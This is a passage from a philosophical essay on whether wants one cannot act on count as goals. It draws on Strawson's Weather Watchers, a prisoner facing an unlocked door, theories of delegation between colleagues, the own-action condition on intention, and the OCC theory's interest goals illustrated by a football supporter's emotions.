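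A defender of the theory can call all these states wishes and reserve "desire" for the rest, as Döring and Eker do with Mozart. But the word "wish" can suggest something light, and Milligan points out that a bereaved person may want someone back more than anything else while seeing that nothing can be done. He calls such desires helpless and distinguishes them from whimsical ones, which concern things the person neither values in themselves nor thinks necessary for a life to go well. Even a whimsical desire can have what he calls a "borrowed seriousness". In his example, a man's best friend has spent years on a theory that a strange substance on a distant planet is water. The man has no interest in the planet, but he wants his friend to be right, so once he understands the theory he wants the substance to be water.

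### The Weather Watchers

The people discussed so far can act, even if they cannot do anything useful about what they want. In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson imagined creatures that cannot act at all, the Weather Watchers. In the passage quoted in Atheist Ethicist's *On Desire 2018. Part 19* (2018), they are intelligent, grow rooted to the ground across the surface of a planet, and take a profound interest in the local weather. They have sensations, thoughts, emotions, beliefs and desires, and they understand that they live in an objective, spatial world. But they lack the physiology for any sort of behaviour and are "not even disposed to behave in any way", so their mental lives have no effects that anyone else could observe.

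A Weather Watcher may spend a dry month wanting rain. It hopes when a cloud comes over the hills and is disappointed when the cloud passes. If this description makes sense, wanting rain cannot simply be a disposition to act, because the Watcher wants rain without having any such disposition. Unlike a paralysed person, it cannot even try to move.

Strawson also argued that desire is essentially connected to pleasure and displeasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he thought some people might be in something like the Watchers' condition, with neurological injuries that had removed their dispositions to act but left their capacity to feel intact.

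Döring and Eker reply that the Weather Watchers have no desires. Atheist Ethicist argues more moderately that such creatures could have desires, but that nobody would have a reason to attribute any to them, because we attribute desires to explain and predict intentional action. The post compares the Watchers' desires to a force that an equal and opposite force always cancels. Such a force might exist, but no observation would give us grounds for believing in it. This is a fair point about the evidence available to an outside observer, but Strawson's story is about what desire is, and a Watcher who has hoped for rain all month would presumably not need to infer its desire from its behaviour.

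Another reply is that the Weather Watchers would act if they could. If the one that wants rain had arms and a cloud-seeding rocket, it would fire the rocket. Perhaps, then, it is already disposed to act and lacks only the means, just as sugar in a bowl is disposed to dissolve and lacks only water.

Strawson anticipated this. According to Milligan, Strawson held that the conditions that trigger a thing's disposition cannot include turning that thing into an agent. Milligan illustrates this with a pile of chemicals that matches his own body. He is disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan und Isolde*, and the chemicals would applaud too if someone organised them into a copy of him, but the pile itself has no disposition to applaud. At most, Strawson thought, such a thing is disposed to acquire a disposition. Michael Smith, a leading defender of the dispositional theory, replied in *Galen Strawson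 and the Weather Watchers* (1998). Milligan cites him among the commentators who treat the distinction between having a disposition and being disposed to acquire one as a quibble, at least in this context.

Smith's position has some merit. A dispositional theory has to distinguish a Watcher that wants rain from one that wants sun, and it can do so by what each would do with suitable equipment. For that purpose, it makes little difference whether we call this a disposition or a disposition to acquire one.

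Milligan objects that if theorists may add any triggering condition, they can find a disposition for every desire, and for much else. Milligan himself would count as disposed to create universes, since he would create them if he became a deity whose powers were directed to doing so. Gandhi would count as disposed to commit serial murder, since he would have tried it if he had come to think it desirable and the conditions right. Milligan therefore proposes that the triggering conditions may not include a change in what the agent believes to be desirable, or in which acts the agent believes would bring about an outcome he desires.

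The ban on changes in what the agent finds desirable is convincing, because the examples of Gandhi and the deity both add a new motive along with the new opportunity. The ban on changes in beliefs about means is harder to justify. It implies that a man who wants coffee but does not know about the machine downstairs has no disposition to go downstairs until somebody tells him. Milligan lets the belief that the opera has ended trigger applause. A prisoner's belief that his door is unlocked is also a belief about his situation, but it brings with it the belief that pushing the door would work, and it is hard to see how the rule could allow the first belief and exclude the second.

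A better rule might let us imagine the agent with more power and information but the same motives. Gandhi would still not murder anyone, and a person who did not care about Mozart would not travel back in time to nurse him, so the rule would not count every outcome as a goal.

The reply on the Watchers' behalf may still get the explanation backwards. The Watcher with the rocket would fire it *because* it wanted rain. If the desire was there all along and explains what the Watcher would do, then the desire cannot consist in what the Watcher would do, since that is an effect of the desire.

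In *Wanting and Affect*, Roughley accepts Strawson's case against dispositions to act and then uses the same method against Strawson's claim about pleasure. He imagines "Disaffected Weather Watchers", which have also lost the capacity for pleasure and displeasure but still set standards for the weather and note whether it meets them. For Roughley, the core of wanting is an attitude that one could express by saying "Let it be the case that *p*", an idea he takes from Anthony Kenny. Action and pleasure are typical symptoms of it. The one capacity the creatures must keep is belief, because they need a conception of things being the case.

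Roughley concedes that this core may not be what we ordinarily mean by "wanting". The more the thought experiment takes away, the less clear it is that ordinary intuitions about wanting still apply. A more moderate view ties desire to a range of manifestations, which need not include action. Owens (2014) develops a general theory of this kind in the tradition of Gilbert Ryle, in which mental states are dispositions to act, think and feel in certain ways. Alvarez adds, in Lauria and Deonna's summary of her chapter, that a desire must manifest itself somehow. A glass can be fragile without ever breaking, but we do not say that someone wants a holiday if she never thinks about holidays, looks forward to one or considers taking one. On a view like this, Strawson's Watchers could have desires because they think and feel, but Roughley's would be a doubtful case.

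### From desires to goals

This doesn't settle whether the Weather Watchers have *goals*. Someone who prefers a narrow concept of goal can agree with everything Strawson says and add that a goal is a desire plus something else, such as a commitment to act. It does sound odd to say that a Watcher's goal is for it to rain.

The disagreement could easily be only about the word "goal". If two psychologists agree about everything the prisoner notices, plans and feels, and disagree only about whether to call the prisoner's desire a goal, they have nothing left to investigate. They have a real disagreement if both use "goal" for a kind of state that explains what people do, think and feel, but differ about whether the prisoner's desire works the way pursued goals do.

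Roughley lists the typical effects of wanting something, and most of them do not depend on being able to bring it about. People try to find out whether it has happened, talk about it and fantasise about it. They notice information related to it, even loosely. They take pleasure in it or suffer from its absence. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is Katie, who wants Ohio State to win a football game. She notices news of the game, chances to get more news, and people discussing it.

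For goals, the relevant effects are probably those on attention, planning for future opportunities, and emotion. Suppose one prisoner can do nothing to escape, a second is digging a tunnel, and a third would merely agree, if asked, that freedom would be pleasant. If the first spots an unguarded gate as fast as the second, has worked out what he would do if he ever got through it, and has the same emotional ups and downs at news of an amnesty, then a theory that groups him with the third is probably classifying him wrongly. If he is much more like the third, the action requirement captures a real difference. Strawson's and Roughley's thought experiments cannot settle this, because it is a question about how human minds work.

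The answer may well differ among the four kinds of inability. The table lists what we might reasonably expect of someone who wants the thing badly.

| The state is | Attention | Planning to bring it about | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond the agent's power now | To possible openings, and to news of them | For the day an opening comes | Hope, fear, frustration |
| Beyond the agent's power always | To any news that bears on it | None | Hope or dread |
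| Settled in the past | To evidence of what happened, if that is in doubt | None | Relief, regret or grief |
| Logically impossible | To the subject, but not to openings | None, once the person understands | Disappointment |

The prisoner differs from the other three because he can plan for what he wants. Lauria and Deonna report that, for Döring and Eker, desires might involve a disposition to form long-term plans, and the prisoner can have this disposition while his cell is locked. The music lover cannot plan for Mozart to have lived longer, because Mozart's death will never become avoidable. So if goals are states that organise attention, planning and emotion together, there is a good case for counting the prisoner's freedom as a goal and a much weaker one for counting Mozart's longer life.

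Grief complicates this a little, because it makes people act. A widower may keep laying two places at the table because he wants his wife back, but he is not trying to bring her back. Milligan thinks that deep helpless desires, such as those in bereavement, perhaps always bring dispositions to act in ways that do nothing to satisfy them. If any desire that leads to action counted as a goal, the widower would be classed with the tunneller.

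### The unlocked door

Felix has been in prison for three years. He wants to be free, but he is certain that nothing he can do will get him out. One night a guard forgets to lock his cell. The next morning Felix happens to lean on the door, and it opens. A minute later he is in the corridor, walking quickly toward the yard.

On one description, Felix acquired a new goal at six o'clock. Until then he had only a wish. When he learned that he could leave, the wish became feasible, he committed himself, and it became a goal. By Döring and Eker's condition, even his *desire* to be free is new, because the night before he thought nothing he did would help. On the other description, for three years Felix had the goal of being free, and it became active at six o'clock.

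Both descriptions have to allow that Felix's desire to get out lasted through the night. Only his belief changed when the door moved, and a man who preferred prison would have responded to the same belief by calling the guard. Both can also allow that Felix formed a new intention, because he could not have intended last week to push this door this morning. In Aristotle's terms, he has just chosen a means to an end he had wished for all along. The disagreement is about whether that end was already a goal.

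Atheist Ethicist gives an argument that seems to favour the old goal. It is aimed at Döring and Eker's further claim that nobody desires what she thinks is already the case. If someone gets what she wants, loses it and starts trying again, their view implies that her desire vanished and then came back from nothing. The post compares the desire to a magnetic field, which we do not suppose disappears when our compass breaks and returns when we buy another a few minutes later. Felix's story allows a similar argument. Suppose the guard relocks the door before Felix reaches it, then forgets again the next night, and the next. The new-goal description gives Felix a separate goal each night, and it seems simpler to give him one goal and several opportunities. But someone who prefers the new-goal description can reply that the wish lasted throughout, so the argument shows that something persists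 without showing that it is a goal.

Felix's state of mind beforehand is better evidence. Imagine that he decided long ago that if he ever found the door open, he would turn left at the stairs and cross the yard before the kitchen shift arrived. If he had also been counting the guards' rounds and keeping fit for the run, he might have a goal even under the narrow concept, because he would already have been acting for the sake of his freedom. So suppose that he has only thought about escaping. As Milligan notes, Strawson is concerned with overt, public behaviour, and working out a route in one's head is not action in that sense. When the door moves, Felix turns left at the stairs without asking himself whether he wants to leave. It is hard to describe this without saying that a goal he already had became active.

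The Rubicon model, which multiplies commitment by the suitability of the situation, fits this Felix well. If his commitment is 0.9 and the suitability of a locked cell is 0, the product is 0. When the door moves, the suitability might rise to 0.8 and the product to 0.72, although his commitment has not changed. The fit is worse if he thought escape hopeless from his first day, because in the model people weigh feasibility *before* they commit.

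George, in the next cell, also wants to be free, but he has never thought about how. When his door moves, he sits down on his bunk. He is due for release in two months, and if the guards catch him escaping, he will serve another five years. After twenty minutes he decides to go. George now has a commitment that he lacked at six o'clock, but he was deciding whether to *escape*, which is a means. He may never have doubted that he wanted to be free, and waiting two months would have led to the same end. For an example of a new end, we would need a man who had stopped caring about freedom and discovered, when his door opened, that he wanted it.

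Felix and George might also differ before either touches a door. The locks normally click at ten at night. If Felix notices the missing click and George does not, the most likely explanation is that Felix's desire to be free was already directing his attention when, as far as he knew, he could do nothing to get free.

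## Wanting what others will bring about

Until the guard forgot to lock his cell, Felix could do nothing to get what he wanted. Other people could easily get what they want by acting, but don't need to, because somebody else is already bringing it about. At ten to five, Hannah wants the client to have the quarterly report by five. The finished report is in a shared folder, and she means to email it as soon as she gets off the phone. She doesn't know that her colleague Ivan has noticed the deadline and started sending it himself, which will take several minutes because the file is large.

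Under Heckhausen and Kuhl's definition, the client having the report is one of Hannah's goals only if attaining it requires her to act. Whether it does depends on how we read "requires".

### Three readings of "requires"

On the *factual reading*, Hannah has a goal only if her action is in fact necessary. It stopped being necessary when Ivan began the upload, so she lost her goal while talking on the phone about something else, although nothing in her mind had changed. When she hangs up and reaches for her laptop, a psychologist cannot explain this by her goal that the client have the report, because she no longer has that goal.

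The result is even stranger if Hannah and Ivan start sending the report at the same moment. Either email would be enough, so neither person's action is necessary. The client receives the report twice, though neither Hannah nor Ivan had the goal that he receive it.

The factual reading also gives the wrong account of helping. *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 1999) uses "adoption" for cases where one agent has a goal because another has it, and only for as long as the other has it. Suppose Ivan is sending the report only because Hannah wants the client to have it. On the factual reading, he makes her action unnecessary by starting, which ends her goal. He then has no goal to adopt, so he stops. Her action becomes necessary again, her goal returns, and he starts again. Nobody helps like this, and adoption makes sense only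 if the helped agent's goal can continue after the help starts.

On the *belief reading*, Hannah must believe that her action is necessary. She believes this while she is on the phone, which explains why she reaches for the laptop. Falcone and Castelfranchi, in *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* (2022), draw a parallel distinction about needing other people. One agent objectively depends on another for a task if the first can't carry it out and the second can, whether or not either knows this. The dependence is subjective if the first agent believes that it holds. Agents decide what to do based on the dependence they believe in, but the objective dependence determines whether they succeed. If the point of ascribing goals is to explain what people do, the belief reading has a clear advantage.

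But now Ivan calls through the wall that he is sending the report. Hannah stops believing that she has to act, so on the belief reading her goal ends. Yet she keeps watching the clock and her inbox, where her own copy should appear, and she would be as alarmed as before if the upload stalled. Only her plan to send the email has clearly ended.

People also pursue outcomes they think will happen without them. A guest helps to push a car out of the mud, knowing that the three people already pushing could manage. On the belief reading, getting the car out is not one of her goals. A defender of that reading might answer that her goal is to do her share, which is probably true of some guests. But it does not fit a guest who pushes harder when the wheels start to slip.

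On the *backup reading*, Hannah's action must be one that would be necessary if nobody else acted. If Ivan and everyone else did nothing, the report would stay in the folder until she sent it. She therefore keeps her goal whatever Ivan does and whatever she knows about it. The readings come apart as the afternoon goes on:

| Reading | Before Ivan starts | Ivan is sending it, and Hannah doesn't know | Ivan is sending it, and Hannah knows | Ivan's computer has crashed, and Hannah thinks he is still sending it |
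|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Goal | No goal | No goal | Goal |
| Belief | Goal | Goal | No goal | No goal |
| Backup | Goal | Goal | Goal | Goal |

The backup reading gives the most natural answers about Hannah, but it needs a further condition. If nobody but the mother acted, nobody would set or mark her son's exam, and he could not pass it. When an outcome is impossible, every action is trivially necessary for it, so the mother's would be too. To avoid this, we have to add that the agent's own action would be enough to bring about the outcome. This condition excludes the mother, but it also excludes two people carrying a piano downstairs, since neither could move it if the other did nothing.

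Even a repaired version would defeat most of the purpose of the action requirement. Hannah could have the goal all week without doing anything about it, as long as she could send the report if nobody else did. The resulting concept lies between the narrow and the wide ones, because it requires only that an agent be able to pursue its goals, not that it do so.

### Relying on someone else

Once Hannah knows what Ivan is doing, she can leave him to it. Falcone and Castelfranchi's 1999 paper calls this *weak delegation*. One agent builds another's independent action into its own plan, without any request or agreement. Applied to Hannah, their conditions are:

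1. She has the goal that Ivan's task be done, which here means that the client gets the report.
2. She believes that Ivan is able to do it.
3. She believes that he will do it in time and, since he is a creature with a mind, that he intends to.
4. She prefers to have it done through him.
5. Its being done through him is a goal of hers.
6. As long as that is so, she also has the goal of not doing it herself.

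The first four conditions make up her trust in Ivan, or her potential for relying on him, and the last two make up her decision to rely on him. While she was on the phone, she was not relying on him at all, because she had no beliefs about what he would do.

The list causes trouble for the action requirement. If we use the belief reading, the first condition conflicts with the third, because someone who believes Ivan will send the report in time does not believe she has to. If we use the factual reading, Hannah has the goal only if her trust in Ivan is misplaced. Neither result is attractive, since people often rely on one another for whole results. The 2022 paper avoids the problem by treating goals simply as states an agent wants to be true. It then defines dependence in terms of goals, so an agent must have a goal before it can depend on anybody for it.

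The theory has two stronger degrees of delegation, which *Delegation and mental states* (2006), a set of slides on a logical version of the theory, lists as mild and strict. In *mild* delegation, the first agent induces the behaviour it relies on without asking for it. Hannah might mark the report in red on the office calendar, knowing that Ivan cannot leave an overdue item alone. In *strict* (or strong) delegation, she asks and he agrees. Ivan then has a commitment to Hannah to send the report, and each believes that the other knows about the arrangement. IGI Global's *What is Goal-Delegation* defines delegation broadly enough to cover the whole range. The delegating agent has an expectation about someone's behaviour, which is a prediction combined with a wish, and counts on that behaviour to reach her goal. The other person may be unaware of this or may have accepted the task.

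Mild and strict delegation are easier cases for a defender of the action requirement, because Hannah does something that leads to the result. She marks the calendar or makes the request, and the client might not have got the report otherwise. But this defense covers only the period before Ivan takes over. Once he has agreed and started, Hannah has no more left to do than if she had only overheard him.

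Hannah may not know what Ivan will do. In what Falcone and Castelfranchi call open delegation, one agent specifies a result and leaves the means to another. They hold that delegating a result always involves delegating at least one action that produces it, although the delegating agent may not know which. So Hannah's goal does require an action by Ivan. Suppose the client's server rejects large files and Ivan drives over with a printed copy. He achieves the result Hannah wanted without doing what she asked, which Falcone and Castelfranchi call critical help. What they call "hyper-critical" help would cover a case where Ivan spots confidential salaries in the appendix and holds the report back, serving an interest Hannah had not considered but leaving her goal unmet.

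The thing we rely on need not have a mind. *Goal Generation and Adoption in Hierarchical Agent Models* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) treats a goal as a state of affairs to be achieved, and counts anything that serves someone's goal as that person's agent, including a cup. Its example is a half-full cup of lemon tea on a café table. A waiter who thinks the cup is still storing somebody's tea will leave it, while one who thinks it serves no purpose may clear it away. Luck and d'Inverno note that the cup has no goal of its own. It satisfies the customer's goal of having the tea stored while she reads the newspaper and does nothing about the tea. If her goal had ended when she put the cup down, the waiter would have no reason to leave it there.

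### Monitoring, holding back and stepping in

A defender of the action requirement can object that relying on someone still involves doing something. Hannah watches for her copy of the email, refrains from sending a second one because it would look careless, and will send the report herself if Ivan's computer crashes. Perhaps one of these is the action that her goal requires.

Monitoring a task does not seem to help bring about its result. Falcone and Castelfranchi define control as an action aimed at finding out whether another action has succeeded, or whether a state holds. Checking whether the client has the report does not get it to him. Control is also optional. Hannah can check for herself, trust Ivan to tell her, ask somebody else to check, or let nobody check at all. If she delegates the task and gives up control, she has nothing left to do, but it would be odd if she could lose a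 goal by trusting Ivan enough not to check.

Monitoring sometimes does contribute, because it lets her know when to step in. If the upload fails at three minutes to five and she notices, her watching will have helped get the report to the client. But the action requirement is then satisfied only because something went wrong. If everything goes well, her watching has no effect on the result.

Refraining has a better claim to count as a required action, since the client would not get a clean copy from Ivan if Hannah interfered. But people constantly refrain from spoiling things. The spectators at a football match refrain from running onto the pitch, and the match could not finish if they all ran on. If their refraining counts as a required action, the final score can be a goal of any spectator who cares about it, and the action requirement was meant to exclude such cases.

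We could count only deliberate restraint. Hannah moves her hand away from the mouse because Ivan is dealing with the report, whereas most spectators never consider invading the pitch. The sixth condition for weak delegation captures this difference by giving Hannah a goal of not doing the task. But suppose that, just before take-off on a plane without internet access, Hannah learns that Ivan will send the report. She cannot interfere, so she has nothing to hold back from. It is hard to believe that she has the goal at her desk but not on the plane, when she wants the same thing just as much and for the same reasons.

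Hannah might also step in, but if all goes well she never does, so she has only a readiness to act. A defender could revise the definition to say that a goal requires either action or readiness to act if something goes wrong. The mother in the first section would then qualify too, since she is ready to help if her son's marks fall. The revised definition would still exclude a longer life for Mozart or sunshine in a thousand years, because nobody can be ready to step in there. It would therefore limit people's goals to what they might in some circumstances influence, which is close to the dispositional theory of desire that the Weather Watchers were meant to test.

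The defender's best option may be to look at Hannah's whole plan. Falcone and Castelfranchi describe the delegating agent as including the other's action in its own plan, and such a plan often includes actions by both. Hannah may intend to ring the client at half past five and go through the figures with him. Her larger goal, an agreed budget, does require her action, and his having the report is a step toward it. This defence works for many cases at work, but not if Hannah is leaving the company that evening and just wants the client to have his report. Falcone and Castelfranchi also note that when one agent adopts another's goal, the agent being helped sometimes has no plan, only a need or a goal.

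### Wanting it to happen without one's help

Hannah doesn't mind who sends the report. Other people want something to happen without their involvement, as when someone wants an apology but refuses to ask for one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes another example, about a committee, from Timothy Schroeder. Suppose Julia has entered a novel for a prize. She knows two of the judges socially, and she wants the committee to choose her book without any influence from her.

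Julia does not count as having this goal on any reading of "requires". Her lobbying is not necessary, and she does not believe it is. If nobody else acted, the committee would never meet, and she could hardly award herself the prize in the way she wants. Unlike Hannah's action, which would merely be superfluous, Julia's lobbying would defeat the purpose.

She may still have something to do. If the judges see the authors' names, her friendships may influence them, and she could ask the organisers to remove the names. The state she wants, a choice free of her influence, would then require her to act. For a clean counterexample to the action requirement, we have to suppose that the committee already reads the entries anonymously and that she does not need to arrange anything.

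She might instead have a slightly different desire, that the committee choose her book *regardless* of what she does. Lobbying would not necessarily frustrate this desire. If the judges would have chosen the book anyway, that remains true after she takes one of them to dinner. But lobbying would make it much harder for her to find out whether they would have, so if she cares about finding out, she has a good reason not to lobby.

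A defender of an action-based theory of desire can still count Julia's attitude as more than a mere wish. The encyclopedia reports Wall's (2009) reply that people have dispositions to act even in such cases, although moderately reasonable people are unlikely to act on them. Julia may well feel an urge to call one of the judges, but that urge seems to belong to a different desire, for the prize itself, which a call might satisfy. The disposition that fits her wish for an uninfluenced choice is the disposition not to call. If that is enough for a desire, an action-based theory can include her, but only by counting restraint as action, with the same consequences as in the football stadium example.

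### Intending what other people do

The action requirement sounds more plausible for intentions. It is natural to say that Hannah *wants* Ivan to send the report, but less natural to say that she *intends* him to, unless she is his manager. Annette Baier argued in "Act and Intent" (1970) that a person can intend only their own actions. Philosophers now call this the *own-action condition*. It explains why nobody can intend that it will rain, an example that the 2007 paper *Delegation and mental states* (Lorini, Troquard and colleagues) takes from John Searle.

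We sometimes say that a manager intends her staff to finish by Friday. Bruce Vermazen, in "Objects of Intention" (1993), argued against restricting intentions to the agent's own actions. Defenders of this condition can say instead that the manager intends to *get* her staff to finish, which is an action of her own. The paraphrase does little to help either side. Getting the staff to finish includes their finishing, so the manager's plans have to be about what her staff do, whichever wording we choose. If her first reminder has no effect, she will try something else, because they still haven't finished.

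Velleman raised a different difficulty in "How to Share an Intention" (1997). To intend something is to settle that it will happen. If Ivan is free to decide whether he sends the report, that seems to be his to settle, and if so, Hannah cannot settle it by intending it. Michael Bratman had analysed two people's intention to paint a house together partly in terms of each intending that *they* paint it. This was a problem for his analysis because neither person can settle that alone.

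Bratman replied in "I Intend That We J" (1999) that I can settle a matter that depends on another person's free choice, provided I can predict how that person will respond. In one of his examples, a man can pump water into a house only if somebody else turns a valve. If he knows that the other man will see him pumping and turn it, he can form the intention to pump water into the house without waiting. Similarly, Hannah can intend that Ivan send the report if she can count on him to send it once she asks. If he is sending it anyway, her intention would not settle the matter, because he has already settled it.

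Researchers on delegation differ on this point. *Delegation as a communicative act* treats relying on another agent as deciding to exploit its action for one's own goal, and expresses this as intending that the other agent will perform the action. Lorini and colleagues would say this is true of only some reliance. They distinguish passive delegation, in which an agent waits for what it expects another to do, from active delegation, in which it thinks it must induce the other to act. Their logic lets us state the difference exactly. As before, let ◇*p* mean that *p* is true now or later, where *p* is "the client has the report". Let *S*◇*p* mean that what everyone except Hannah is now choosing guarantees ◇*p*, whatever she does.

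- Hannah has the *goal* that *p* if she wants ◇*p* and does not believe that *p* is already true.
- Hannah *intends* that *p* if she has the goal that *p* and also believes ¬*S*◇*p*, that the others' choices do not guarantee it.

Lorini and colleagues call the extra clause a dependence belief, meaning the belief that one's own intervention is needed. So they include the belief reading of "requires" in their definition of intention but not in their definition of a goal.

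In passive delegation, Hannah wants Ivan to see to it that *p*, doesn't believe that *p* is true yet, and thinks the others' present choices may already guarantee that he will see to it. Wanting Ivan to bring *p* about includes wanting ◇*p*, so she has the goal. But if she thinks those choices may guarantee that he brings *p* about, she must also think they may guarantee ◇*p*. Intending that *p* requires believing that they don't, so she doesn't intend that *p*. She also doesn't intend that Ivan see to it. In active delegation, she believes that Ivan won't see to it that *p* unless she intervenes, and she does intend that he do so.

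The dependence belief does not quite match its description, because the operator *S* concerns what other people are choosing *now*. Suppose that Ivan will decide tomorrow whether to send the report, and Hannah is almost certain he will send it. Nothing anyone is choosing today guarantees that the client will get it. If Hannah realises this, she has the dependence belief, so under the logic she counts as intending that the client get the report, even if she thinks she can safely leave it to Ivan. A definition of intention needs the belief that one will have to step in, rather than the belief that others have not yet settled the matter.

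This problem does not affect the distinction between goals and intentions, which has a good basis. An intention settles a question about what to do and prompts a search for means. According to Lorini and colleagues, an agent that wants *p* and believes that its intervention is necessary is at the beginning of a planning process, while for Bratman an agent that intends *p* must already intend to do something toward it. On either view, intentions guide the agent's own conduct, so it makes sense to limit them to what that conduct can affect. Wanting the client to have the report does not settle any question about what Hannah will do, so there is no obvious basis for limiting goals in the same way. Formal work on goals often drops this limit. For example, *Goal Formation through Interaction in the Situation Calculus* (De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2020) uses a model whose prioritized goals need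 not be actively pursued.

In the Rubicon model, by contrast, a wish becomes a binding goal when the person forms a goal intention, so any limit on what we can intend also limits our binding goals. Someone who uses "goal" in this way can consistently say that Hannah's goal ended when Ivan called through the wall, since her intention to send the report ended then. But she kept checking her inbox and was ready to take over at once if the upload failed. To explain this, the Rubicon theorist needs another state with the same content as the supposedly lost goal and most of the same effects.

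## Interest goals and the emotions

While Ivan's upload was running, Hannah hoped that the report would arrive by five and feared that it would not, though she had nothing left to do about it. One theory of emotion explains such feelings by treating the state she wanted as a goal, whether or not she was pursuing it. In *The Cognitive Structure of Emotions* (1988; second edition 2022), the psychologists Ortony, Clore and Collins distinguish emotions by how a person construes a situation. Fear, for example, is a negative feeling about an undesirable event the person envisages. This description does not include a racing heart, because people can be afraid without one.

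On this theory, people judge events by their goals, actions by their standards and objects by their tastes. Goals are "representations of desired states of the world", a broad definition much like Austin and Vancouver's. One example is Othello's goal of keeping Desdemona's love and fidelity. He can do something toward it, but a good deal depends on her.

### Three kinds of goal

In 1988 Ortony and colleagues divided goals into three classes. An *active-pursuit goal* is one that a person tries to achieve by acting, as a student tries to finish a degree. An *interest goal* is a state that a person wants to see hold but usually does not pursue because they have little or no control over it, as when a mother wants her son to pass his exam. "Interest" here means a stake, as in having an interest in a company, not curiosity. A *replenishment goal*, such as eating, comes back after the person has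 satisfied it.

This list of goals draws on an earlier one by Roger Schank and Robert Abelson, whose *Scripts, Plans, Goals and Understanding* (1977) was about how people, and possibly computers, understand stories. If a woman in a story is hungry and then picks up a restaurant guide, readers connect the two facts by supplying a goal. Schank and Abelson's list included satisfaction goals, for recurring needs such as food and sleep; achievement goals, for things like a better job; and preservation goals, for keeping what one already has, such as good health. Replenishment goals are close to satisfaction goals, and many interest goals are about preserving something. But Schank and Abelson used goals mainly to predict what a character would do next, while a theory of emotion also has to cover wants that lead to no plan.

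The second edition keeps interest goals. Its index lists active-pursuit, interest and "reference" goals, but has no entry for replenishment goals. The preface does not list the classes of goal among the major changes. It does describe an increase from twenty-two to twenty-four types of emotion and a longer discussion of intensity. Ortony and colleagues also now write of the "emergence conditions" of an emotion instead of its "eliciting conditions", because they no longer think of emotions as things that wait for the right conditions to set them off.

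### Why the theory needs interest goals

In the theory, hope, fear, joy, distress and pity depend on how desirable or undesirable an event is. *Appraisal, the Value System, and Primary Sources of Intensity*, a chapter of the second edition, describes this desirability as relative to the person's goals. Yet people have all these emotions about events they cannot influence. So either some goals are about states the person cannot influence, or the theory cannot explain a large part of emotional life.

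The mother is overjoyed when her son passes. If his passing is not one of her goals, the theory needs some other goal to explain her joy. She has the goal of helping him, but she would be just as happy to learn that he had passed without needing her help. If helping him were her only goal, that news should slightly disappoint her.

Her tastes also cannot explain why she is anxious the day before the results and happy the day after. In this theory, a taste is a standing like or dislike of an object, which can be a person, so her love for her son is a taste. But she loves him equally on both days. The obvious candidate for an explanation is her attitude toward a state that was uncertain and then came about.

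Another way to avoid interest goals is to say that people who care about distant events are really pursuing their own enjoyment. Elliott (1992), in *The Affective Reasoner*, describes a program based on the theory, in which simulated taxi drivers have emotions about what happens to them. He illustrates how the program organises its knowledge with a touchdown in American football, which can stir fans' emotions through what he classes as entertainment goals. Fans do pursue entertainment, since they buy tickets and turn on the television. But a supporter would usually choose a dull win over a thrilling defeat, even though the defeat may well be better entertainment. If she enjoys the dull win more, that is probably because she already wanted her team to win.

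### A supporter's afternoon

Lena is watching her football club on television on the last day of the season. The club will stay in the top division if it wins and go down if it draws or loses. She is alone in her flat, two hundred miles from the ground, so the players cannot hear her.

Before the match, her emotions are about a prospect, and they depend on how desirable or undesirable the outcome is to her and how likely she thinks it is. Suppose that staying up is worth 10 to her and going down −10. Suppose also, as a simple illustration, that the strength of a hope or fear is the outcome's desirability or undesirability multiplied by its likelihood. If she gives her club a 40 per cent chance of staying up, her hope is 10 × 0.4 = 4 and her fear is 10 × 0.6 = 6.

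| Moment | Chance of staying up | Hope | Fear | Emotion about what has just happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick-off | 0.4 | 4 | 6 | None yet |
| Her club scores | 0.7 | 7 | 3 | Joy |
| The other side equalises late on | 0.2 | 2 | 8 | Distress |
| Her club scores in added time | 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.5 | Joy, strengthened by surprise |
| Final whistle | Settled | None | None | Joy, gratification and relief |

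The goals scored are themselves events, which Lena finds desirable or undesirable because of how they affect her club's chances. The theory treats likelihood and unexpectedness as separate variables. The last goal was unlikely, so her hope for it was weak, and its unexpectedness made her joy stronger when it came. The theory also has thresholds, so a fear of 0.5 might be too weak for her to feel.

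At the final whistle, her earlier hope and fear lead to two new emotions. She had hoped that the club would stay up, and it has, so she feels what the second edition calls gratification and the first called satisfaction. She had also feared that it would go down, and it has not, so she is relieved. If the match had ended in a draw, she would have felt disappointment instead of gratification, and instead of relief an emotion with no ordinary English name, which the book calls "fears-confirmed".

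The multiplication rule is too crude because it makes hope strongest when the outcome is certain. A supporter whose team leads by four goals with a minute left has more or less stopped hoping and started celebrating. Any serious formula would need to let hope fade as certainty approaches. That would change the numbers in the table, but they still wouldn't depend on Lena's control over the match, because the second column gives the chance that the club stays up, whatever the cause.

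Then the camera shows the losing goalkeeper in tears, and Lena pities him. Her pity depends on how bad she thinks the result is *for him*, whether she likes him, and whether she thinks he deserved it. But its central variable is how undesirable his misfortune is to her. So she must want him, at least slightly, not to suffer. She has never met him, and it would be strange to say that she has been pursuing his happiness. Her neighbour, who supports a rival club, is delighted by the same pictures.

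The man who scored the winner also wanted his club to stay up, and for him it was an active-pursuit goal. In the theory's example of a World Cup final, the winning side's players and supporters are elated, while the losing side's are devastated. The players have more control over the result than the supporters, but their joy is the same type of emotion. The difference in control may show in other ways. The scorer can be proud of what he did, since pride depends on how praiseworthy an action is, and the effort he has put in may make his feelings stronger. Lena can also feel a sort of pride if she identifies closely enough with the team to form what the theory calls a cognitive unit with it, which fits with the way supporters say "we scored".

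Clore and Ortony (2013), in *Psychological Construction in the OCC Model of Emotion*, hold that appraisals are aspects of a situation that distinguish one emotion from another. They reject the common reading of the theory as an account of what triggers emotions, an impression the table could also give. On their view, Lena's interest goal is part of what makes her feeling one of hope rather than some other emotion. What mechanism produces the feeling is a separate question.

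### From interest to pursuit and back

In July the club announces that it will close unless it finds two million pounds by the end of August. Lena has wanted it to survive since she was a child, but has never had to act on that wish. Now she organises a collection, writes to the council and persuades her employer to sponsor a stand. The club's survival has become an active-pursuit goal for her. In late August a local builder pays the rest of the money, and she stops. She still wants the club to survive, and would be miserable if it closed, but its survival is an interest goal for her again.

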